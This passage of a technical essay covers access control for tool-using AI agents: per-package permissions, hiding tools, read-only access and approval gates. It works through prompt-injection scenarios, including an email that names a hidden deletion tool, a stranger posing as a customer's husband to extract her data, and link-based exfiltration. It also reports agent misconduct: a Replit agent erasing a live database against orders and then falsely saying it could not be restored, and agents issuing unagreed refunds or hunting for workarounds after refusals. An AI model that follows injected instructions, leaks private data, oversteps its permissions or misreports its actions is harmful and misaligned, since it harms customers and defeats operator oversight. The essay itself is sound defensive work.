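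If we count only permissions to call functions, the support agent has twelve without a policy and eight under its policy, a reduction by a factor of 1.5. If indirect calls count, it still has all twelve under the policy, so the factor is 1, meaning no reduction.

### Learning a policy from test runs

*GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025) enforces permissions at a lower level, on a program's system calls. Attackers can disguise malicious code in many ways, but the code has to go through the operating system to read a file or contact another machine. However, Go compiles an application and all its packages into a single program, so the operating system can't identify which package is responsible for a call.

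For each system call, GoLeash goes back through the call stack (the record of which function called which), skips Go's standard library and attributes the call to the first outside package or part of the application it finds. It then sorts the call into a category, such as reading files or connecting to a remote machine. In a trial phase, the developer runs the application on its normal tests while GoLeash records which categories each package uses. Once the developer approves this record, it becomes the policy. If a package later violates the policy, GoLeash can log the violation or shut the program down.

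The policy also includes the chain of packages that led to each call. If package A has never used the network, it can't get access by calling package B, even if B uses the network legitimately. A system that looked only at the last package in the chain would allow that call. Checking the chain doesn't require a rule about which package may import which.

Cesarano and colleagues tested GoLeash on five large Go projects, including Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers. They had no collection of real malicious Go packages, so they wrote five kinds of malicious code based on documented attacks and inserted each into one package at a time. GoLeash detected 98% of the 3,265 resulting versions, while a single policy for the whole application detected 32%. The single policy missed every version that sent system information to an outside server, because the applications already made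 the same kinds of system call for legitimate reasons. These results are strong evidence for separate permissions per package. GoLeash increased processor time per request by a moderate 1.3 to 5.1%.

GoLeash can miss malicious code in a package that already has the permissions the attack needs. It may also raise false alarms when an application does something legitimate that it did not do during the trial phase. Testing produced no false alarms, but it used the same workload from which the policy was learned, so the result is weak evidence about normal use.

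All these systems need to tell packages apart. Java build tools sometimes rename a package when they bundle it into an application. *Classport* (2025) points out that a permission tied to the old name then no longer matches the running code, so the policy silently stops applying.

### What changes when the caller is a model

The tools behind an agent are ordinary software, so an operator can apply package permissions to them directly. The host checks each call the agent writes, and a system like GoLeash or the subset rule can control what the tool does next. Together, these checks cover the agent's call to change_plan and the hidden call to run_script. Checking one of the agent's own calls takes a tiny fraction of the time the model needs to write it.

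Setting an agent's permissions is harder than setting a package's. In the npm system, a package's developer declares what it needs, while Mir infers this from the source code. But no source code lists the calls that a model will make, so neither a developer nor an analyser can work them out from code in advance. Test runs could in principle show which calls an agent needs, but those calls depend on the request, whereas a package does much the same work for every user. An unusual but legitimate request could therefore look like an attack.

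*Aletheia* (2026) instead tests whether a coding agent needs the permissions that a project's rules request for it. It runs a task in a sandbox with all of those permissions, then in sandboxes that each lack one, and compares whether the agent completes the task. This tests directly for surplus permissions, but the result applies only to the task tested, and an agent may do the same task differently on another run.

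Gaps in the policy also matter more for agents, because an agent can read the error message after a refusal and look for another way to finish the task. A package that makes a forbidden call usually fails with an error, and an enclosure stops the whole program.

GoLeash does not catch harmful use of a permission that a package legitimately has. Such misuse is unusual for packages, because most need few permissions (the median package in Kubernetes used three categories of system call), but it is the usual case for agents. The support agent must be able to send mail, and an attacker who steers it will use the same send_reply function with a different address and text. A permission for the Mail module treats both calls the same way.

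## Removing a module from the agent entirely

An agent with no access to the Mail module can't send any mail, so it can't send the wrong mail. "No access" can mean three things, which don't protect equally well. The host can leave the module's functions out of the list of tools it shows the model. It can show the functions but refuse every call to them. Or the operator can withhold the credentials the functions need, such as an access token for the account database, so that the database rejects the request even if the function runs.

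### An email that names a hidden function

Suppose the host has hidden the Admin module from the support agent, and a customer tells the agent by email to call delete_account on someone else's account. The model can now write that call, because the email contains the function name that the host left out.

A call to an unlisted tool can still run if the host doesn't block it. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes this flaw in a server that lets agents manage Kubernetes clusters. The server offered three settings for restricting its tools, including one meant to leave only the read-only ones. Before version 3.6.0, it applied these settings when it listed its tools but not when it ran them, so any client that knew a tool's name could call it. The entry rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

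A model may also try to call an unlisted tool when no attacker is involved. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) reports that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b called a tool named apply_patch 860 times in published logs, although nobody had defined one. The model had probably learned the name in training.

If the host refuses the call, the attack fails even if the model has the function's name. Hiding the function as well makes the model less likely to attempt the call. For *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) wrote 200 tasks designed to get a model to use tools outside its role. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer asks an analytics agent for an urgent refund. When the forbidden tools were listed without guidance, three models chose one of them in 48.5% to 68.5% of the tasks. The rate fell to between 4% and 37% when the prompt listed the permitted tools and forbade the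 rest, and to zero when a proxy between the agent and its tools removed the forbidden ones from the list.

The zero follows from the design. The other figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Uppala made the models call a tool on every task. The proxy also checks each call when it arrives, because injected text could name a tool that isn't on the list.

Withholding credentials can also stop calls that one function makes to another. If change_plan calls run_script and the script has only the agent's credentials, it can't delete anything from the account database. But if the Billing module has its own credentials for that database, the script can use them, which brings back the confused deputy problem. In Takashita's inventory of a coding agent, missing credentials also limited what the shell could do.

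| Form of no access | Email names delete_account | change_plan calls run_script |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden only | runs if the host accepts unlisted names | runs |
| Refused when the agent calls it | does not run | runs |
| No credentials | runs, but the database rejects the deletion | can delete accounts only if Billing supplies credentials |

### How products combine the three

GitLab is a platform for developing software. Its *Agent tool governance* describes a beta feature that lets an administrator set each tool to "Always Allow", "Always Ask" or "Always Deny". A denied tool is invisible to the agent, and the user is never asked to approve it. If the agent's plan needs the tool, the agent receives an error stating that a governance policy has made it unavailable.

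The rules can differ by user role and project, and a project can tighten its group's rule for a tool but not loosen it. If the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools, which is the safe way to fail. But administrators set rules tool by tool, so to deny a module they must deny every tool in it, and a tool added later needs its own rule. GitLab also gives two defaults for a tool that nobody has configured. One depends on the tool's category and requires approval for writing and deleting, and the other always allows the call.

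According to Anthropic, a deny rule in Claude Code that names only a tool, such as the shell, removes that tool from what the model sees. If the rule adds a pattern, such as shell commands that begin with "rm", the tool stays visible and only matching calls are blocked. One rule can deny every tool on an MCP server, and a narrower rule can't then allow any of them.

GitHub's MCP server handles missing permissions differently depending on the type of access token. With an older type, the server checks the token's permissions at startup and hides the tools it can't use (GitHub, 2026). With a newer type, the server shows every tool, and GitHub's API rejects any call the token doesn't permit. If a user signs in through OAuth, a standard for granting one program limited access to another, the server can ask for further permission when a tool needs it. Hiding the tools is mainly a convenience here,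 because the token already limits what the tools can do.

### Why absence should be the strongest setting

If an agent can't call a module's functions by name or reach them by any other route, they can't run on the agent's behalf, whatever the model has read or misunderstood. If the task doesn't need those functions, removing the module doesn't get in the way of the task. Removal also doesn't depend on somebody having classed each function correctly, as read-only access does, or on a person judging each request well, as approval does.

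If the host only hides the support agent's Admin module, the agent may still be able to call delete_account by name. Of the ways that removing a module can fail, this is the easiest to fix, because the host can check every call against the policy before running it.

The other route into Admin, through change_plan in the Billing module, is still open and is harder to close. The operator could remove Billing too, but then the agent couldn't handle refunds or plan changes, which are a large part of its work. If Billing stays, a programmer probably has to rewrite change_plan before the agent really has no access to Admin.

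The task may also need a tool in the removed module. A customer may ask to close an account, which requires delete_account. A refund may fail for a reason recorded only in the log, and read_log is in Admin even though it changes nothing. The agent then has to pass the request to an engineer, which is reasonable if such requests are rare, but not if a fifth of the emails are about closing accounts.

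These premises are also hard to satisfy together. The more modules an operator removes to close indirect routes, the more likely it is that some task needs one of them.

### Modules that appear when a task calls for them

The agent's needs change from one email to the next, so a fixed policy has to allow every module that any of its tasks might use. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the tools that its current task needs. Existing agents often have more than that. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with customer records, includes 136 tasks that forbid certain tools or arguments. In 57.4% of 2,176 runs, a tool with one of the restricted names was available to the agent on at least one turn. The agent didn't necessarily call these tools, and some of them may have been allowed with other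 arguments.

With dynamic removal, the host adds a module when a role or task requires it. If the agent decides when that is, an injected instruction can prompt it to request the module. A dynamic policy therefore needs an outer limit that the agent can't change. Without one, the agent may still be able to get the unloaded modules. *ToolRegistry* (Ding and Stevens, 2026) describes a library that can leave out a tool's full definition to save space and let the model search for it later. This doesn't forbid the tool's use, because the library checks permissions separately, when it runs a call.

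Removing a module partway through a conversation can also make the next turn slower and more expensive. Model providers cache the beginning of each request, which includes the tool definitions, so deleting a definition forces the provider to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic's Claude Code avoids this when it is using tool search. It keeps a newly denied tool's definition in the request, and the host blocks any calls to that tool. Without tool search, Claude Code deletes the definition, and the provider has to reprocess the conversation.

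### A test of role-scoped skill delivery

Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested dynamic removal in a setting much like the support agent's. They work for Skilder, which sells the system they tested. An agent using the system starts with four general tools and a catalogue of roles, such as "Tier 1 Support" or "Billing Admin". When the agent "learns" a role, it receives that role's instructions and tools. It can run a tool only through the function call_tool, which returns "ACCESS DENIED" if the tool belongs to no role the agent has learned. The operator fixes the catalogue's roles before the session starts.

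The researchers compared this with two other setups. In the first, a flat list, the agent saw all 15 tools from the start and no program checked its calls. In the second, a coordinator passed work to four specialist agents. Six models attempted 13 scenarios, ten times each for most of them. All the tools returned made-up data, and a simulated permission layer stood in for the real product.

One scenario was an attack on admin functions. The user asked an ordinary support question, then claimed that a manager had verbally approved deleting some user accounts and that the deletion was urgent. Four other scenarios covered ordinary work, such as looking up a customer's plan.

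| Set-up | Destructive admin call ran, of 60 attacks | Ordinary tasks completed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 23 | 229 |
| Coordinator with all four specialists | 3 | 211 |
| Role-scoped delivery | 0 | 198 |

All 23 destructive calls under the flat list came from three of the models, while the other three refused every time. The coordinator handed the request to the admin specialist in half of its runs, and the specialist usually refused. With that specialist removed, the coordinator setup ran no destructive calls, so ordinary removal worked as well as the role catalogue.

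No forbidden call ran under role-scoped delivery in any scenario. This shows that the simulated layer worked as programmed, and the flat list was a weak baseline because it had no checks. A fairer comparison comes from a scenario in which the agent had to offer a customer other remedies before a refund. With the flat list, agents issued refunds too early in 9 of 30 trials. Adding an outside check on the order of the steps prevented all early refunds without hiding anything, and the agents completed 27 of 30 trials. With role-scoped delivery and the same check, agents also issued no early refunds, but they completed 24 trials. The check provided the protection, at least for this kind of rule.

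Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3 accounted for most of the lost ordinary tasks, as they often failed to find or learn the right role. The other four models completed 157 of 160 tasks with role-scoped delivery and 159 with the flat list. All three failures with role-scoped delivery came from Claude Opus 4.7, which handled the refund requests correctly but told customers about the system's inner workings and treated the role's instructions as a prompt injection. Its suspicion is understandable, since the instructions arrive in a tool call's result.

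The savings depend on the number of tools. With 15 tools available, one customer lookup used 7,247 tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for) with role-scoped delivery and 4,404 with the flat list. The two were about equal at 30 tools. At 225 tools, role-scoped delivery used 9,084 tokens and the flat list used 51,330. These are single runs of one model without caching, and caching would make the flat list cheaper. Role-scoped delivery was slower, taking roughly 9 to 12 seconds instead of 3 to 6, because the agent has to find and learn a role first.

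Stettler and colleagues let an agent keep the tools of every role it has learned, so it can gain direct access to the whole catalogue during a conversation. An attacker who can get the agent to learn a role gains that role's tools. To guard against prompt injection, the operator should therefore treat every role in the catalogue as available from the start. The learning step saves tokens and leaves a useful record, but the operator contains the agent by limiting the catalogue.

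### What goes wrong when a tool is missing

An agent without the right tool should tell the user that it can't help, but models often call a different tool instead. Uppala tested this with 100 requests that the permitted tools couldn't satisfy, this time letting the models decline. With the forbidden tools hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of cases and Qwen 2.5 7B in 86%, but Llama 3.1 8B in only 29%. These are small models, and stronger ones may do better. *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect inappropriate calls from the model's internal state before they run. On a standard benchmark, the method stopped 52% of them while blocking 5% of the appropriate calls.

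The substitute can be harmful even when the agent has permission for it. In another of Stettler and colleagues' scenarios, a customer demanded a $1,200 refund from an agent that was allowed to refund at most $500. The agent was supposed to refer the request to someone else, but in 9 of 60 trials it refunded $500, which the customer had not agreed to accept. Similarly, a support agent that can't delete an account might change the customer to a free plan and report that the account was closed. Operators can make such substitutions less likely by giving the agent an approved way to hand the request to a person.

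Somebody also has to update the policy when the company's work changes, adding the modules that new tasks require and removing those that no task uses any more. People soon complain about missing access but usually not about surplus access, so policies tend to loosen over time. Deny rules can also stop matching a tool when a programmer renames it. Claude Code warns at startup if a deny rule matches no known tool, unless the name in the rule contains an underscore. The names of all tools from MCP servers contain one, so operators get no warning about the tools most likely to change without notice.

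Removing a module shortens the agent's list of tools, which leaves the model more room for the task. GitHub (2025) found that 3 to 10 of its most used tools took up about 60% to 90% less of the model's context window (the text it can consider at once) than the default toolsets. A shorter list should also make it easier to choose the right tool, but the evidence for that is mixed. In Uppala's test of 140 permitted requests, hiding the forbidden tools raised Llama's success rate from 73.6% to 82.1% and Haiku's from 16.4% to 18.6%, but lowered Qwen's from 59.3% to 48.6%.

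## Read-only access: what it protects and what it leaves exposed

With the Admin module removed, the support agent can't read the log that might explain a failed refund. Read-only access suits cases like this, where the agent needs information but has no reason to change anything. But a function may change data even if its name suggests it only reads. For example, find_customer also updates a "last viewed" time.

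### What counts as a read

Defining a read by its effect is safer. Let *s* be the state of all the systems the operator cares about, such as databases, files and mailboxes. When the agent calls a function *f* with arguments *a*, the function leaves those systems in a state *s′*. The function is a read if *s′* = *s* for every possible *a* and *s*. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the documentation for one of the protocol's programming libraries, defines read-only tools almost the same way, as tools that "don't create, update, or delete data in any system" and whose only side effect is to use computing resources.

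The definition covers every possible argument because a read-only setting permits all calls to a function, not just one. A function that normally looks up an order but cancels it when given a certain option isn't a read. A function that calls another function that writes isn't a read either, even if its own code only reads.

By this definition, find_customer isn't a read. But the agent can't do its job without looking up customers, so the operator may want to list a few harmless fields and ignore them when comparing *s* and *s′*. The "last viewed" time is an obvious candidate, as long as nothing important depends on it. If the company deletes accounts that nobody has viewed for two years, for example, the agent's lookups will prevent some accounts from being deleted.

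Database queries raise a similar problem. In SQL, the usual query language, a query that fetches data starts with SELECT, but it can also call a function stored in the database, and that function may write data. A tool that runs any query the model gives it therefore isn't read-only unless something else prevents writes, even if nearly all the queries are harmless.

A badly written query can also run for so long that customers can't load their invoices. Read-only access doesn't prevent this, because the query changes no data, so the operator must separately limit the number of queries and how long each can run. The current MCP specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires servers to limit how often clients can call their tools.

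The hardest case is a web request. Suppose the agent fetches a page and includes a customer's phone number in the URL. The request is a read because it changes nothing in any system the operator cares about, but the owner of the server that receives it can now find the phone number in the server's log.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Security engineers distinguish integrity, which means that nobody makes unauthorised changes, from confidentiality, which means that nobody learns what they aren't entitled to know. Under a strict test, private data stays confidential only if changing it would change nothing an outsider can observe. The web request fails this test because a different phone number would produce a different web address.

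Read-only access protects the integrity of a module's data but not its confidentiality. The model receives the data that a function reads and can pass it to any other tool the agent is allowed to call. A picture marked read-only in an enclosure stayed secret only because the enclosure also blocked system calls.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names the three conditions that together allow an attacker to steal data through an agent:

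- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads text that an attacker could have written.
- It has some way to send data out.

An attacker can then plant an instruction for the agent to fetch the private data and send it to them. The third condition, a way to send data out, is easy to overlook because an agent can do this by requesting a web page, loading an image or giving the user a link to click. A single module can meet all three conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code and publish changes that outsiders can see.

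The support agent meets them too, with the Records module set to read-only. The read_inbox tool returns emails written by strangers, find_customer and read_history return private data, and send_reply can write to any address. Suppose a stranger emails with a plausible claim to be a customer's husband and asks for her address and recent purchases. If the model treats the claim as true, the agent looks up the customer, reads her history and replies with the details. The host runs all these calls without asking for approval, and none of them breaks the policy. The customer's record is unchanged except for its "last viewed" time.

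A similar principle, the "Agents Rule of Two", doesn't cover every such leak. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes it as a rule that an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change state externally. An agent that only reads would pass, although it could still leak data through a web address. Willison's third condition is the better test for leaks.

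### Closing one of the three routes

Willison argues that removing an agent's ability to send data out is usually the restriction that reduces its usefulness least. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* gives the example of OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker but isn't meant to keep malicious instructions from reaching the model.

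Partial limits on sending are hard to get right. Anthropic allowed Claude's web-fetching tool to open only addresses that the user had typed, a search had returned or a previously fetched page had contained. According to Willison, a researcher used links on fetched pages to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.

The support agent has to read and answer strangers' emails, so the operator can only limit its access to private data. If the host can verify the sender's address, it could let the agent look up only the customer with that address. Limiting send_reply to the original sender wouldn't help here, because the original sender is the attacker.

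The operator could also limit the agent to drafting replies, which a person then sends. Even a draft can leak data if the program that displays it loads images from outside servers. Willison describes a flaw of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let its agent email the user without approval. When the user opened such a message, loading an image in it could send data to an outside server.

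Attacks of this kind have become much harder since Willison named the trifecta. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code for Anthropic on 72 prompt injection scenarios. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models when an automatic reviewer checked the agent's actions. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he suspects that the reviewer would miss a malicious software package that appears to be part of a project's normal setup. McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, notes that the best-known attacks are still research demonstrations. But he also cites a Google study showing a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts on public web pages between November 2025 and February 2026.

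For a company that uses a recent model, any one email probably has a small chance of causing a leak. But a support inbox receives many emails, and an attacker can keep trying with almost no effort. Limiting lookups to the sender's own record takes comparatively little work, and it works even when an email fools the model.

### The labels that a server's author provides

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server's author can attach four optional labels, called annotations, to a tool, including one that marks it as read-only. The protocol gives each label a cautious default.

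| Annotation | What it indicates | If the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | the tool changes nothing | assume it may change things |
| destructiveHint | its changes may destroy data, not just add to it | assume they may |
| idempotentHint | repeating the same call has no further effect | assume it may have one |
| openWorldHint | the tool deals with outside parties or content | assume it does |

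A web search should have both readOnlyHint and openWorldHint set to true. The first means that the search changes nothing, and the second indicates that its results may contain text from an attacker. No annotation marks a tool that reads private data, so a host can't detect all three of Willison's conditions from the annotations alone. In April 2026, a Model Context Protocol proposal for trust and sensitivity labels was still a draft.

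The July 2026 specification requires the host to treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, had asked during the original design how a program could use a hint it couldn't trust. The designers compromised by letting each host decide how much weight to give the hints.

The protocol's maintainers reported in March 2026 that most hosts trust a server once the user has chosen to install it. This is a weak basis for letting a call run without approval, because a user may install a server for its usefulness without knowing how carefully its author labelled the tools. The maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox wherever an operator needs a guarantee.

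A company that writes its own tools can check the labels against the code. But even an accurate label can't reflect what the other tools in the session do. The maintainers give the example of a tool that searches email, which may be safe on its own but dangerous alongside a tool that can send data out.

### The operator's own classification

An operator who doesn't trust the author's labels can relabel the functions. A programmer could relabel the support agent's twelve functions by reading the code, but for a few thousand tools the operator would probably want a language model to draft the labels.

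*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that showed agents such labels. Claude Sonnet 5.5 sorted 3,264 tools into "read", "write" and "administer" by their names and descriptions. A person who independently labelled 150 of the tools agreed with the final labels for 82% of them. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the final label was "write" and the person's was "administer". Therefore, at most seven disagreements, less than 5% of the 150 tools, were about whether a tool only reads or can make changes.

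That is a good result, but the tools were simulated, so no hidden code could contradict their descriptions. Real descriptions can be wrong or incomplete. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) presents a program that compares each tool's description with its code and checks for mismatches, including side effects the description leaves out. find_customer would have this kind of mismatch if its description mentioned only the lookup.

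### Finding a tool's effects in its code

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that doesn't rely on tool descriptions. In its example, a tool is described only as writing text to a file, but its code also sends the length of the text to an outside service that collects usage statistics. On a confidential project, even the length may reveal too much.

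The system's static analyser first follows the tool's code to every library function that can affect the outside world, such as one that writes a file or opens a network connection. It then produces a short summary called a synopsis. For the example tool, the synopsis lists a file write that depends on the path and the text, and a network write that depends on the text. Before each call, a program on the user's side compares the synopsis with a policy and decides whether to allow the call.

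An analyser that examines only a tool's code can't determine which path the model will supply later. If the policy allows writing only inside the project folder, the analyser has to reject the tool, because some possible call would write elsewhere. This is a false rejection whenever the actual call would have stayed inside the folder.

To avoid such rejections, Adam and colleagues add small sandboxes inside the tool. The tool's developer replaces each file write with a version that first checks the path against the policy for that call. The developer might forget a sandbox or pass it the wrong policy, so the analyser also checks that every effect has a sandbox and that no code can alter the policy before it reaches the sandbox.

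The researchers built a prototype for tools written in Rust and tested it on three recorded sessions with a coding agent. Each session had a version that did what the user wanted and one with a harmful difference. In one harmful version, the model saved a secret key in the wrong folder, and in another, a tool secretly reported its use to an outside server. In the third, the agent was about to publish a project that contained a secret key.

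| Protection | Wanted versions allowed, of 3 | Harmful versions blocked, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| One sandbox with a fixed policy around the whole server | 2 | 1 |
| Static analysis only | 2 | 3 |
| Static analysis and small sandboxes | 3 | 3 |

The perfect score covers only six cases, all chosen by the researchers, so it shows that the idea can work but not how often it will. The prototype also received a suitable policy for each request. In real use, a person or a model would have to write those policies and could get them wrong.

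Static analysis alone should do better at sorting functions for a read-only setting than it did in this test. Its one false rejection occurred because it could not determine where a tool would write, whereas a read-only setting depends only on whether the tool writes at all. One tool on the same server only produces a plan and has no outside effects, so the analyser can clear it for any policy. The analyser would still reject find_customer and other useful tools that write only to a log or a cache.

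Databases are a bigger obstacle because the analyser can detect that a tool sends a query to a database but not what the database does with it. It therefore has to treat the query as one that might change data. The same is true of shell commands and web services. Most of the support agent's functions probably do little more than query a database, so the analyser might be unable to classify even read_history as read-only.

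Many tool servers are written in Python or JavaScript, which are also harder to analyse than Rust. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) explains that MCP servers register their tools in many ways, so an analyser may not find the functions an agent can call. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), a static analyser missed all seven JavaScript servers in a set of nine deliberately vulnerable ones. Running the servers in a sandbox and watching their behaviour exposed all seven. A test run can show that a function writes, but it can't prove that a function only reads, because it can miss a write that happens only with unusual arguments.

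If the tool runs on someone else's server, the operator also needs proof that the server is running the code the analyser examined. Special hardware can provide this, but only if the server's owner cooperates.

### Blocking the write itself

If the database or file system refuses every write, an operator doesn't have to predict what a function will do. Some products instead use a filter that lets through only the commands or queries that look like reads. Such a filter has to work out the effect of a command from its text, and people have repeatedly found ways past command filters. A database role (an account with a fixed set of rights) that can't write is much stronger, because the database checks the role's rights when a write is about to happen, however the query is worded.

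A read-only database role may still be able to change data, because many databases let a stored function run with the rights of its owner instead of the caller's. This is another case of the confused deputy problem. To prevent it, the database's administrator has to make sure that the role can't call any stored function that writes data with its owner's rights.

A read-only role could also break the support agent's find_customer function. The lookup would succeed, but the database would reject the update to the "last viewed" time, and the whole function might then fail with an error. A programmer would have to remove that update or move it to a separate program that has permission to change only that field.

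For files, the equivalent is a read-only mount, which lets the agent read a folder but not change it. Anthropic offers three modes for the folders that Claude Cowork can use: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The third suits an agent that has to create documents in a folder that also holds the user's own. It doesn't fully protect the user's documents, because an agent that can write to a file may be able to replace its contents.

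Whichever mode applies, the system has to check a file's actual location. A permitted folder can contain a link to a file outside it, and the agent could use that link to reach the file. Anthropic therefore advises developers to follow the link first and then check where it leads.

All three modes let the agent read, so none of them would have prevented the leak in which Claude uploaded a user's files through Anthropic's own address.

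### When reads can run without approval

The maintainers of MCP suggest that a host might skip the confirmation when a trusted server labels a tool as read-only. The label establishes whether the call could change something, but the operator also has to consider where the data the tool reads could go next.

If the agent has no way to send data out, reads can safely run without approval, even when the data is private. Claude Code's sandbox roughly follows this pattern, allowing reads but blocking the network by default. An agent can also read freely if everything it reads is public, whatever other tools it has.

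When an agent needs both private data and a way to send it, the host can track what happens in the session. MCP's maintainers give the example of a rule that blocks tools with outside contact once the agent has accessed private data. Under this rule, a research assistant could search the web and then read confidential files, but it couldn't go back to the web in the same session.

Such a rule doesn't suit the support agent, which has to look up a customer before it can answer her email. Its host could let find_customer, read_history and read_invoice run without approval if each returned only the sender's own data. The log in the Admin module may well mix many customers' data, so as long as the agent can send mail freely, read_log should stay unavailable or require a person's approval, even though reading the log changes nothing.

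## Requiring approval before a call

An operator who wants the support agent to read the log occasionally, but not freely, can require approval for each call to read_log. In the formal model, a call to *f* with arguments *a* then runs only if the approver allows that call, though *f* stays in the agent's direct reach *D*. Approval has no fixed place on a scale between read-only and full access, because the agent's access depends on the approver and can range from none, if they refuse every call, to full access with a delay, if they allow every call.

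### A refund from request to receipt

Suppose a customer complains that the company charged her twice, and the agent writes a call to issue_refund for $60 on invoice 8812. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a university lecture, describes a gate that would handle this call in roughly five steps:

1. The host intercepts the call and holds it.
2. The host shows the approver the exact call, including the customer, the invoice and the amount.
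3. If the approver agrees, the host records the decision with a digest of the call. A digest is a short code computed from the call's content, and changing one digit of the amount would produce a different code. The record also contains the approver's identity, an expiry time (15 minutes in the lecture's example) and a random number that the host accepts only once.
4. Just before the call runs, the host computes the digest again and checks that the facts behind the decision still hold. If a colleague has refunded the invoice in the meantime, the host stops and prepares a new request.
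5. The host runs the call and saves a receipt of what actually changed.

The digest stops the agent from getting approval for $60 and then refunding $600, and the random number stops it from refunding $60 twice. The receipt is useful because an agent's own report of what it did can be wrong. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform erased a live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. It then told him that the data couldn't be restored, but restoring it worked.

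*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a working gate for 14 agent frameworks. The gate scans each call's arguments for patterns typical of attacks, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. While a call is on hold, the agent can't run other tools or query the model. The reviewer sees the tool's name, its full arguments and the warning signs, and has five minutes to decide. According to the lecture, a host should never treat an approver's absence as permission, so an agent that works through the inbox overnight would have to leave its refunds until morning.

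Even exact arguments don't show the approver that change_plan calls run_script. A programmer could rewrite change_plan so that it prepares the script first and runs it only after approval. The approver would then see the script, but would also have to understand it.

### One call, one session or always

Many products let the approver allow more than the call on the screen. Anthropic's *How we approach security* explains that users of Claude Code, for example, can approve an action once or allow it automatically from then on. For issue_refund, these approvals would differ as follows.

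| Grant | What the agent may do | When the grant ends |
|---|---|---|
| One call | refund $60 on invoice 8812 | after the refund, or when the approval expires |
| One session | refund any amount to anyone | when the session ends |
| Always | refund any amount to anyone | when somebody removes the rule |

If the support agent works through the inbox in one long session, a grant the approver makes for an honest customer in the morning also covers a refund a fraudster requests in the afternoon. A permanent grant moves the function to full access, so an approver can undo the operator's policy with one click. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks.

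A host could also create such grants automatically after a user has approved the same kind of call many times. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) advise against this in *Let the Agent Do It?*, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Repeated approval, they argue, may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. They also want users to be able to indicate whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. If the approver refuses the $60 refund without saying more, the agent may look for another way to pay the customer the same amount.

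Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested standing rules on people from outside the software industry. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group decided on every action separately. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), much as an operator chooses settings for modules.

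Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still made most decisions case by case. The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided on each action. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran under standing rules, participants approved 133 at the time. Yan assigned some later participants directly to the standing-rules group instead of at random, and doesn't explain why that group approved more. The results still don't support the idea that choosing rules in advance makes people stricter.

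### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and its August 2026 figure was 97%. The company takes these rates as a sign that many people approve without reading the prompts. That may be true, but the rates alone can't prove it.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and the user approves 93% of the 1,000. The 70 refusals could include all ten harmful requests or none of them. More generally, if *H* of *N* requests are harmful and the user refuses *R*, the refusals include between max(0, *R* − (*N* − *H*)) and min(*H*, *R*) harmful requests. Even a careful user would approve most requests, because most are harmless.

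Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests people pay more attention to plans, but the two figures don't measure the same thing, because a user may reject a plan that isn't what they wanted.

One response to fatigue is to reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that a sandbox that let the agent work freely within set limits cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use of Claude Code. This figure does not measure whether people judge the remaining requests any better.

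Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to supervise code edits, which a programmer can undo. It doesn't work for refunds or emails, because they have already been sent by the time the user interrupts.

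*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 coding-agent users about how closely they review their agents' work. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share among the other respondents was 67%, not a significant difference. The rates for any single kind of action were much lower, from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

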